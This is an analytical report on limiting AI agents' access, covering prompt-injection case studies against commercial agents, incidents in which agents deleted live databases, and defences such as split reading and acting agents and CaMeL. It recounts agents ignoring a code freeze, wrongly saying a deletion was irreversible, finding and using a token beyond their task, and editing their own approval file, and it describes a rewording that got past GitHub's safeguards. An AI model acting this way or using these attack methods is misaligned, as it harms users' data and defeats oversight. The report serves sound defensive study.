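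Missing context can cause harm even without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The company allows payments to this vendor and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise this as a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules didn't cover the case. Something similar seems to have happened in Australia, where an AI assistant booking gym classes reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026).

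Narrower entitlements help with only some of these mistakes. The invoice agent needs permission to pay vendors, and only a limit tied to the task would distinguish an invoice from a renewal. Google gives the simpler example of an agent that emails private information to the wrong "Mike". The agent would have needed the same permission to email the right one.

ASD and its partners conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out payments and probably the customer database, so a company that followed the advice would have little use for the assistant described here.

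In one respect, an agent is easier to restrict than a person. An employee would soon complain about having to request mailbox access every morning and give it up an hour later, but software can make such requests in the background all day. Tight limits become a burden when a person has to approve each request, and OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight.

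## What has gone wrong when agents held broad access?

An agent can cause damage without having excess access. In Google's example of an agent emailing the wrong "Mike", the agent had only the permission it needed. To judge whether least privilege would have helped in an incident, one has to know what access the agent had, what access its task required, and whether it could still have done the harm with only the required access. It also matters whether anyone lost anything, because many of the best-documented cases are demonstrations by security researchers.

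### Eleven attacks on AI products

Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on agents and assistants, and name the security principles that each one violated. Going by their text, six violated least privilege. All eleven violated secure information flow, which means that data or instructions passed between places the system should have kept apart. (Their summary table lists fewer principles for Cursor than the text does, but includes both of these.)

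| Product | What the attacker could get | Least privilege violated? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user's emails and other private data | Yes |
| Devin, through its port tool | All the files on the agent's machine | Yes |
| Devin, through other tools | Secrets stored in its working environment | Yes |
| Cursor | Secrets from the code and the developer's own files | Yes |
| Claude Code | Secrets from the developer's machine | Yes |
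| Agents that operate a computer | The ability to run commands on that computer | Yes |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | All the user's conversations from then on | Not listed |
| Amp | The ability to run commands on the developer's machine | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | The user's account | Not listed |
| Command-line tools that use a language model | Control of the clipboard, or stolen data | Not listed |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Not listed |

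Christodorescu and colleagues describe these attacks as real, but they name no victims. Some attacks also depended on the user's choices. For example, the attack on Cursor, a code editor, worked only if the developer had turned off human approval of the agent's actions.

In the Copilot case, an attacker sent the user a message. When the user asked Copilot to summarise it, Copilot followed instructions in the message, searched for sensitive information and put what it found into a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Copilot needed only that message to write the summary, and if it had been unable to read anything else, it would have had no sensitive information to leak. But other requests require searching the whole mailbox, so the limit on access would have had to be specific to this request.

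The programming agent Devin had a tool, meant for testing, that made a web server on its machine reachable from the internet. A malicious web page hijacked Devin, which then started a server exposing its entire file system and used the tool to make it public. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest limiting the tool to a fixed range of ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections, and keeping that setting out of the agent's control. This would narrow the tool's access, but a hijacker could still publish the same files if Devin could start a server on a permitted port. To match the task, the permission would also have to limit which folders the server can show.

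The count of six probably understates how often narrower access would have helped. ChatGPT Operator, an agent that used a web browser, was investigating a problem report on GitHub when an attacker sent it to another site and had it copy the user's personal details. The task didn't require access to that site. Amp, another programming agent, could edit the settings file that listed which commands it could run without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues class this as tampering with the trusted computing base, but ordinary programming work also doesn't require permission to edit that file.

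In two other cases, DeepSeek's chatbot and the command-line tools, the harm came from the model's output text, part of which the user's browser or terminal treated as commands. Taking tools away from the model would have made no difference, because the fix has to be in the program that displays the output. An audit of the model's permissions would not have found the problem either.

The count of eleven out of eleven needs care too, because any successful prompt injection violates secure information flow almost by definition. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases to show a variety of weaknesses, so the proportions don't estimate how common each one is. Still, the count suggests that tracking where instructions and data come from would address more attacks than reducing permissions would. However, the paper lists reliable information-flow control for language models as an open problem,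 while companies can already remove permissions.

### Private code in public comments

In July 2026 the security firm Noma Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an AI agent respond to problem reports and other events in a code repository. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers posted a report in a public repository, written as if from a sales executive. The agent then read an introductory file from one of the same organisation's private repositories and posted its contents in a public comment. The attack required no password or programming, and a small change of wording was enough to get past GitHub's safeguards against it.

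Answering reports in a public repository doesn't usually require access to private ones. If the agent's credentials had covered only the public repository, the researchers could still have hijacked it and made it post nonsense, but it would have had no private code to leak.

Reporters disagreed about who was at fault. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) called it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's setup. Both descriptions are reasonable. GitHub can't patch the model to never follow a stranger's instructions, but its customers can choose which repositories the agent's key opens. Noma asked only for a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had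 not added when The Next Web published its article.

GitHub's connector for agents had already leaked data in a similar demonstration, which Willison described in 2025 as an example of the lethal trifecta. The user only asked the agent to look at the open reports, and it published the names of the user's private projects along with personal information.

Attackers outside research labs are trying this as well. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, reported planted instructions in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several suppliers. These attempts aren't evidence of actual losses, but Microsoft advises companies to treat any workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, tools for reading files or a way to communicate externally.

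### Deleted data

Agents have also destroyed data without an attacker. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it then deleted the app's live database, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025).

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to and delete the live database. It didn't need that access during the freeze, so narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Replit's fixes included separating databases, presumably so that an agent working on a test version can't reach the live data.

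Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data, so the lasting damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The agent had told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to roll back an app, including its database, to an earlier state.

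On 24 April 2026, the Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the firm that hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some had no records for people who were arriving to pick up their cars. Accounts of the recovery differ. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says that PocketOS got its data back two days later, but The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* describes a partial backup with significant gaps.

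Most public information about this incident comes from Crane's own posts, and it isn't clear how the agent got the token that Railway accepted. The Indian Express reports that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and then found the token elsewhere in the system. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says that the agent had been granted access to Railway. A review of the agent's permissions would have revealed the danger if PocketOS gave the agent the token, but could easily have missed it if the agent found the token in a file, because an agent that can read files can also use any passwords and keys in them.

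In either case, the token could do far more than a routine task required. Crane complained that Railway asked for no confirmation and that the token wasn't restricted to one environment, such as the company's test system. When he asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence of what caused them. But if the guess was the cause, a token that worked only on the test system would have made it harmless. The backups were lost because the same token could delete them.

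In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar case from July 2026, in which Anthropic's newer model Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Here too, giving the agent credentials for only the test database would have prevented the loss.

A case from Swedish television is harder to judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of a whole season. The backup had failed, so the editors had to restart from the raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the programme, attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI. The reports don't explain what the agent was there to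 do. If its job was to manage files, it may well have needed permission to delete some of them, and a working backup would have been the better protection.

Permissions limit an agent only when something outside the model enforces them. Lemkin's freeze and Cursor's rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them were both instructions to the model. Crane described system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model, as "advisory, not enforcing". In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

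### The Drift tokens

Attackers caused the largest loss in this group by stealing credentials, which didn't depend on a model making a mistake. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, and connected it to those companies' other software. For each connection, Drift held a token, a string of characters that lets one service use an account at another without the password. In August 2025 the attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

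Larsen, Lin and colleagues investigated the theft for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). The attackers were active from 8 August until at least 18 August. They exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. One of their queries could return up to 10,000 support cases at once.

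A chatbot that passes sales enquiries to Salesforce probably needs to look up and create customer records, but it probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases. Limiting the kinds or number of records it could access would have reduced the theft, although the attackers could still have taken whatever data the chatbot did need. The theft was more serious because the support cases contained passwords, which could give the attackers access to systems that Drift wasn't connected to.

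The same theft also shows how a narrower grant can limit damage. The attackers had tokens for Drift's email connection, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in Google Workspace, Google's office software. They could reach only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. Google found that they had accessed a very small number of accounts. This is Google's description of its own product, and the number may be small partly because few customers used the email connection. But the limit held after the attackers had the tokens, which is when least privilege is supposed to help.

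The tokens also stayed valid when nobody was using them for a legitimate task. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them all on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. That day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Access tokens that expired within hours would not have been enough alone to stop the attackers, who had also stolen refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

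Drift being an AI product made little difference, because any other software with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. The incident is still relevant to general-purpose agents because they tend to collect connections like Drift's.

### What the surveys measure

Individual incidents can show that narrower access would have prevented a particular loss, but not how much it reduces losses overall, because agents that have too much access and work without trouble don't make the news. A few companies have published figures that seem to fill this gap, but most of these companies sell products for controlling access.

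Teleport, which sells identity and access controls, commissioned a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025 (Teleport, 2026). Among organisations with "over-privileged" AI, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Teleport describes this as 4.5 times more incidents, but the figures measure the share of organisations that reported any incident, not how many incidents each one had or how serious they were.

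Pitts (2026), writing for Teleport in *2026 Research*, claims that least privilege can cut incident rates by nearly 80%. The survey can't support this. Companies that use AI heavily tend to give it more access and also have more occasions for something to go wrong, which could explain much of the difference in incident rates even if the access itself were harmless. An organisation that has had an incident is also more likely to have checked its AI's access and found it too broad.

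In the same survey, organisations that felt confident about their use of AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to have caused the difference. Pitts suggests that the confident organisations had probably deployed more complex systems, which could also explain the incident rate among organisations with over-privileged AI.

The survey's definitions are also loose. 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one. The total, 59%, is the overall rate we would expect if about 71% of the organisations were in the over-privileged group. Since 70% of respondents said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get, Teleport probably used this answer to define the group, and probably counted suspected incidents too. If so, the least-privilege group contained only about 60 organisations, and about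 ten of them reported an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that the survey's definition of AI included compliance automation and machine-to-machine communication, so many of the incidents may have had nothing to do with general-purpose agents.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the data security firm Cyera, identifies 344 verified cases in which agents damaged organisations, drawn from more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. In 188 of these cases (55%), no outside attacker was involved. If that is roughly right, companies that worry only about prompt injection are neglecting about half of the problem.

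Cyera's count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running over those years or how much access they had. NHI Mgmt Group, which analysed the study, reports that Cyera put 59 of the 344 cases, about a sixth, in a category that covers poor access control, bypassed safeguards and agents that gained extra privileges. Narrower access can also limit the damage from a simple error, as it would have at PocketOS, so that fraction doesn't measure how many cases least privilege could have prevented.

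Other surveys measure precautions rather than harm. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a manager at the access-control company JumpCloud cites the company's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. A quarter of their organisations required a person to review high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. This suggests companies are relying less on human approval, but the survey doesn't show whether those that dropped the requirement had more incidents.

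A better study would compare similar agents doing similar work, some with broad access and some with narrow, and record both the damage they caused and the tasks they failed to finish. Researchers could do this much more easily in a laboratory than in a company.

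## How does splitting an agent contain a hijacking?

Several research groups have made laboratory comparisons of this kind, using agents split in two. The reading agent handles emails, web pages and any other text an attacker could have written. The acting agent has the tools that could do serious damage, such as those for sending mail or changing code. Papers often call these the quarantined and the privileged model. The idea comes from programs like OpenSSH, where the process that communicates with users who haven't logged in runs without superuser privileges.

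Splitting an agent doesn't contain a hijacking if an attacker who hijacks the reading agent can also hijack the acting agent through what the first passes to the second. OpenSSH's monitor only has to handle a few fixed requests, but an acting agent often needs some information about the untrusted text to decide what to do. The main designs differ in how much of that information they let it receive.

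### Passing nothing the acting agent can read

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the strictest design. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the acting agent sees the request but never the email. It asks for the email, and a controller, which is ordinary software, fetches the text and stores it as `$VAR1`. The acting agent then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the reading agent, stores the reply as `$VAR2`, and tells the acting agent only that the summary is ready. When the acting agent asks to display `$VAR2`, the controller shows the user the summary.

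If the email contains an instruction to forward invoices, the reading agent may try to obey it, but it has no tools to do so. The acting agent can send mail, but it sees only the name `$VAR1` in place of the email's text.

Willison's one exception lets the reading agent sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on. Any other output could contain a new injection, even after passing through several models.

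He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the acting agent undoes the protection. An attacker can also trick the user into leaking private data, for example by getting the summary to include an offer of a funny picture to anyone who pastes a block of scrambled text into a certain website. The scrambled text would contain the user's data.

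The design also rules out a lot of useful work. An agent built this way can summarise a customer's complaint, but the half that can act on it has no information about what the customer wants.

### Tracking where each value came from

An acting agent can do harm even if it never reads untrusted text. Suppose the user asks it to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The acting agent makes a sensible plan and has the reading agent find the address. But a line planted in the notes makes the reading agent return the attacker's address, and the acting agent sends the document there. In a Google DeepMind paper, Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and presented CaMeL, a system they built to fix it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

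Willison's design protects the agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) but not its data flow (the values those actions use). Any design that fixes the plan in advance has the same gap. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. Text planted in the report can't add a step to the plan, but it can end up in the email.

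In CaMeL, the acting model writes its plan as a short program before any untrusted data arrives. To find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program fetches the email, has the reading model extract an address, and sends the reminder there. A special interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, tags each value with its source and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it is tagged as untrusted. A policy can then allow the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user for approval.

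CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and its developers call the tags capabilities, though the tags differ somewhat from the unforgeable tickets that Hardy had in mind. They work more like the value tracking that Rajani and colleagues recommended for cases where capabilities alone fail.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, combined with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed about 2.8 times as much text.

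A later test found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed the task in 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the number fell from 34 to 18. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but a drop of nearly half with both models is hard to dismiss.

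They also looked at why attacks failed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, when the user asks for a summary of recent payments, an attacker can't steal money if the plan has no step for sending it. The split generally stops these attacks without any tracking. In the other 47, the plan contained the actions the attacker needed, so only the tracking and the policies could stop the attack.

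Across the runs that finished, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policy checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. On these figures, the checks prevented a handful of attacks and reduced the ordinary work completed by almost half. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance and not designed to exploit the values in a plan. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve defences looked strong under the same kind of testing before Nasr and colleagues broke them.

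In two of the five successful attacks, the planner defeated its own isolation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The acting model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said. No untrusted text had reached the model, but its program let whoever wrote the file choose from everything the agent could do.

Tracking is also easy to get wrong, and CaMeL's interpreter misses a dependency that its designers meant to track. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, the interpreter marks the variable as secret when the change happens, but not when the program skips it. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, and the program can send the variable out. This isn't an easy attack, because the planner would first have to write such a program. The version of CaMeL for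 several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) has the same fault.

### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

Willison described a much simpler arrangement from a 2025 paper on secure design patterns. A user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate reading agent examines each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can cause its own delivery to accounts, but it can't affect the decision about any other file. This resembles Bernstein's image converter, which was safe because it handled data from one source at a time.

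*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to harder tasks. Its reading agent can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence. The developer also has to keep lists of values short, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

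Suppose a stranger files a bug report about an insecure method of storing passwords and adds a request to create a file called backdoor.py. Ordinary code numbers all the project's files before the reading agent sees the report. The agent then reads the report and a copy of the project, and fills in a form. It chooses the type of bug from a list of about 50, picks one of three sizes for the repair, and identifies each relevant part of the code by file number, first and last lines, and a role from another list, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". The form might describe a security issue needing a small repair in file 212, lines 40 to 58.

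Ordinary code turns the file number back into a name. A planning agent, which has seen the form but not the report, examines a clean copy of the project and writes three repair plans. A judge compares the plans. It can read the original report and might be hijacked too, so it can return only the number of the best plan. The acting agent receives the form and the chosen plan, and makes the repair on another clean copy.

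The request for a back door never reaches the acting agent, because no field on the form can hold it. If the reading agent created the file itself, the file would exist only in a copy that nobody uses for the repair.

Jacob and colleagues built two other agents this way. The shopping agent judges products partly by their reviews. Its reading agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and the acting agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. To report the times the other person suggested, its reading agent selects from a list of hourly slots. It can also store a description of the meeting, which goes into the calendar without the acting agent reading it, as in Willison's design.

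| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, split | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks' zero success rates were more or less guaranteed. Jacob and colleagues tried only one type of attack on each agent, but their case for security rests on what the form can hold rather than on how well a model resists attacks.

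The shopping and calendar agents did their ordinary work as well as before, because a few numbers or time slots contain most of what those decisions require. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer repairs. A bug report describes in words what the program should have done, and a list of suspicious lines omits most of that description. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a form of information that worked at all for this agent. A general-purpose agent would need a suitable form for every kind of task, including tasks nobody anticipated.

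### Passing short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) replaces the form with a short piece of ordinary text. The acting agent works on the task but can't see the untrusted material. The reading agent sees that material and everything the acting agent has done so far. At each step it can offer a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. The hint only has to supply what the acting agent is missing for its next move, not summarise the whole bug report.

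On 232 bug reports with planted instructions, an undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed the attacker in 97.0% of cases. With hints, the split agent fixed 62.5% and never obeyed. When Hu and colleagues blocked all communication between the halves, the acting agent fixed no bugs because it had no description of them.

Hu and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The undefended agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and attacks on it worked 41.5% of the time. CaMeL completed 30.9%, and no attacks worked. The agent with hints completed 62.9%, and attacks worked 0.1% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, since they cut its allowed retries from ten to three to save money. They put its score with all ten at about 35%. Although the agent with hints did slightly better overall than the undefended one, it did worse on the messaging tasks, completing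 66.7% of them compared with 90.5%.

This design can't offer the guarantee that a form does, because a hundred characters is enough for "delete the file tests/login.py". It relies on the observation that attacks on the newest models usually need long, persuasive text. Hu and colleagues also use a language model to check each hint for signs of an injection, and they instruct the acting agent not to treat hints as commands. All of this depends on models behaving well, so the acting model is still part of the trusted computing base.

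Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design, which few others in this field have done. They used another model to write and refine malicious hints, and planted instructions in the bug reports for the reading agent to copy them out. The reading agent complied every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and in 11 of those (4.7% of the total) the acting agent did what the attacker wanted. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded. They concluded that the successes were largely luck, but an attacker who can file many bug reports may need only one to succeed.

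Longer hints improved the agent's work but also made attacks more likely to succeed, so a developer has to choose a maximum length. With hints of up to 100 characters, the agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended one.

### Passing free text

The loosest design passes along sentences, as hints do, but without a length limit. The reading agent can write any summary, and the only protection is that it doesn't hold the dangerous tool. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) measures how much this protection achieves on its own.

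Cheng and Tsao used attacks from a public contest Microsoft had organised, in which people tried to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. After removing failures and duplicates from the contest's 461,640 attempts, they had 22,899 attacks that had worked against older models. They tried all of these on a single agent running GPT-5 mini in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The agent could both read the emails and send mail, and 649 of the attacks (2.83%) succeeded.

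Next they repeated those 649 attacks against three other arrangements. In the first, one agent read the mail and wrote a summary, and a second agent, which could send mail, saw only the summary. In the second, a single agent kept all the tools but had to put what it read into a structured format, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary and any actions required. The third used both measures.

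| Contest scenario | Attacks that beat one agent | Succeeded with the split alone | Succeeded with structured output alone | Succeeded with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emails | 149 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Ten emails | 211 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Ten emails, with document retrieval | 116 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Same, with budget figures to steal | 173 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 2 (0.31%) | 92 (14.18%) | 0 (0%) |

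The split helped far more than the format did. This makes sense because a single agent has already read the attacker's message by the time it fills in the fields, and it can still send mail. The format is also much looser than Jacob and colleagues' form because its summary field can contain any text.

With both measures in place, 63.7% of the injections still leaked into the summaries. Cheng and Tsao's filter only recorded suspicious summaries without blocking them, so the acting agent received them all, but it ignored every injected instruction. They think this happened because summarizing removed the persuasive language around the instructions. If so, the protection came partly from the acting model's judgement and partly from the missing tool.

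The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. No successes in 649 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, so the experiment doesn't show that structured output adds any protection beyond the split.

Choosing only attacks that had already worked also exaggerates the improvement, because it guarantees a 100% attack success rate against the single agent. Some of the 649 probably succeeded by luck, as Hu and colleagues' 11 did, and would have failed against the same agent on a second attempt. This can't explain the gap between 92 successes and 2, because both arrangements faced the same attacks.

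More seriously, the contestants wrote their attacks for other models and other defences, and nobody tried to write an email whose summary would hijack a second agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge this. They didn't test whether any of the other 22,250 attacks might work better against the split agent than against a single one. They also didn't measure whether the split agent still did its ordinary work, so an assistant that never sent any mail would have had a perfect score. Both researchers work for Trend Micro, a security company, which is another reason to want an independent test.

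### How much risk a split removes

Let p be the chance that a malicious message hijacks an agent that reads it, and L the loss if the attacker then controls all the tools. For a single agent, the expected loss from each such message is pL. Now suppose the agent is split into one that reads and one that acts. Let r be the loss that a hijacked reading agent can cause alone, and q the chance that the hijacking spreads to the acting agent. The expected loss is then p(r + qL).

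Cheng and Tsao's results give p = 2.83% and, for the split alone, q = 2/649, or 0.31%. If an attacker's control of the tools would cost a company $100,000 and a misleading summary would cost $1,000, the expected loss per malicious email is about $2,834 with a single agent and about $37 with a split agent. Of that $37, $28 comes from the reading agent and $9 from attacks that cross to the agent with the tools.

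If a hijacked reading agent could do no harm, the risk would be about 325 times smaller than with one agent. If bad summaries cause a loss of only $1,000, it is 76 times smaller. A stricter boundary, such as a form, could remove at most $9 of the remaining risk. To reduce the other $28, the company would have to limit what the reading agent can damage or check its summaries.

Splitting helps only if r + qL is less than L. It helps little when the reading agent can do most of the damage itself. If that agent can search the whole mailbox and load web images, an attacker can steal the mail without involving the acting agent. If r is $90,000, splitting reduces the risk by only about a tenth.

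The split also fails when nearly every hijacking crosses it. If the acting agent carries out whatever the summary recommends, q is close to 1 and the split is slightly worse than a single agent. The same happens if the acting agent reads untrusted text itself. Both bug-fixing designs let the acting agent read the project's code, on the assumption that attackers can write only the bug report. An instruction hidden in a code comment would reach the acting agent directly.

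Neither p nor q is a fixed property of a design. In Hu and colleagues' test of their own system, attackers who knew how it worked hijacked the reading agent every time, and 4.7% of the attacks crossed. With the same losses as before, the risk is about $5,700 per attack. That is much lower than the $97,000 for their undefended agent, but about 155 times the figure from Cheng and Tsao's recycled attacks.

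Attackers can also try more than once. If 100 different emails each had the average chance of success reported by Cheng and Tsao, there would be a 94% chance that at least one hijacked the single agent and a 0.9% chance that at least one crossed the split. A determined attacker would do better by learning from each failure.

### False but well-formed data

These designs limit where data can go or what form it can take, but none of them can tell whether it is true.

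One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. The agent then does what the user asked, but with the attacker's file. Garby and colleagues' own system, which also tracks the source of every value, resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, and both failures were of this kind. Its planner can declare in advance that a payment may depend on a file's contents. Without that declaration, the system blocks the forged request, but also every legitimate payment that depends on a file. CaMeL failed on the same case, which its developers consider outside the problem they set out to solve.

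Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed to hijacking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the acting model write a complete plan before the reading model saw the screen. Each plan had to cover many possible screens, and the average plan had about 40 branches. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the best unprotected agents.

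Most of these plans included a step for closing cookie notices. The researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the reading model directed the agent to click on it, which sent the agent to the attacker's website. In this attack, which they call branch steering, a false observation leads the agent down a branch the plan already contains, without adding any instruction to the plan. Checking the page's underlying code or asking a second model caught some of these tricks, but Foerster and colleagues found ways around both checks.

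*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Untrusted data must not influence which branch an agent takes, or the important details of what it does to the outside world. Few useful agents could meet this standard in full, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that should read an email and, if it requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. They think the deepest open problem in the field is determining which tasks like this can be secured.

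Typed forms reduce the harm from false data but don't eliminate it. A malicious bug report can still send the acting agent to the wrong lines of code. One fake review will hardly move the median score, but a few dozen could. Text planted by an attacker can also distort a summary for a human reader, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this.

To resist a false value, a system has to compare it with something the attacker can't change. Suppose the office assistant's reading agent reports an invoice as an amount and a supplier from the company's list, and the payment system takes the bank account number from the company's own records. A forged invoice could then make the company pay a real supplier too much, but it couldn't send the money to the attacker's account.

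## Can a general agent get only the authority each task needs?

A split agent works best when a developer can decide in advance what information its two halves need to exchange. The main alternative is to keep one capable agent and change its permissions as its task changes. The office assistant would have access to the mailbox while summarising the mail, and could make payments only while paying an invoice.

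Companies already have most of what they need to grant and withdraw permissions quickly. It is much harder to work out which permissions a request in ordinary language requires.

### Identities and tokens

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. The agent keeps the same identity for as long as it exists. It normally has a minimal role, takes on a stronger one for a particular task, and returns to the minimal role when the task ends.

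Without this discipline, access tends to grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to look for problems. Then somebody wants the agent to fix them too, so the team grants it write access, usually more than it needs, and never reviews the decision. Temporary access also builds up if nobody sets an expiry date.

An agent's privileges usually take the form of a token. The crudest kind is a fixed key that works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your account, uses tokens with an expiry time and a list of "scopes", which are named permissions such as reading files. But Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a scope called `email.send` doesn't specify who may receive the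 email, what it may contain or which task it is for. A short expiry time limits how long an agent can misuse such a token, but not what the agent can do with it before it expires.

Sometimes a service offers no permission as narrow as the task. The add-on that connects Slack to Google Drive asks for permission to see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Drive files so that it can create files and change who can see them. *OAuthHub* (2026), which examined this and ten other apps, suggests that Google's permission scopes are too coarse, so apps have to fetch more data than they need and filter it themselves.

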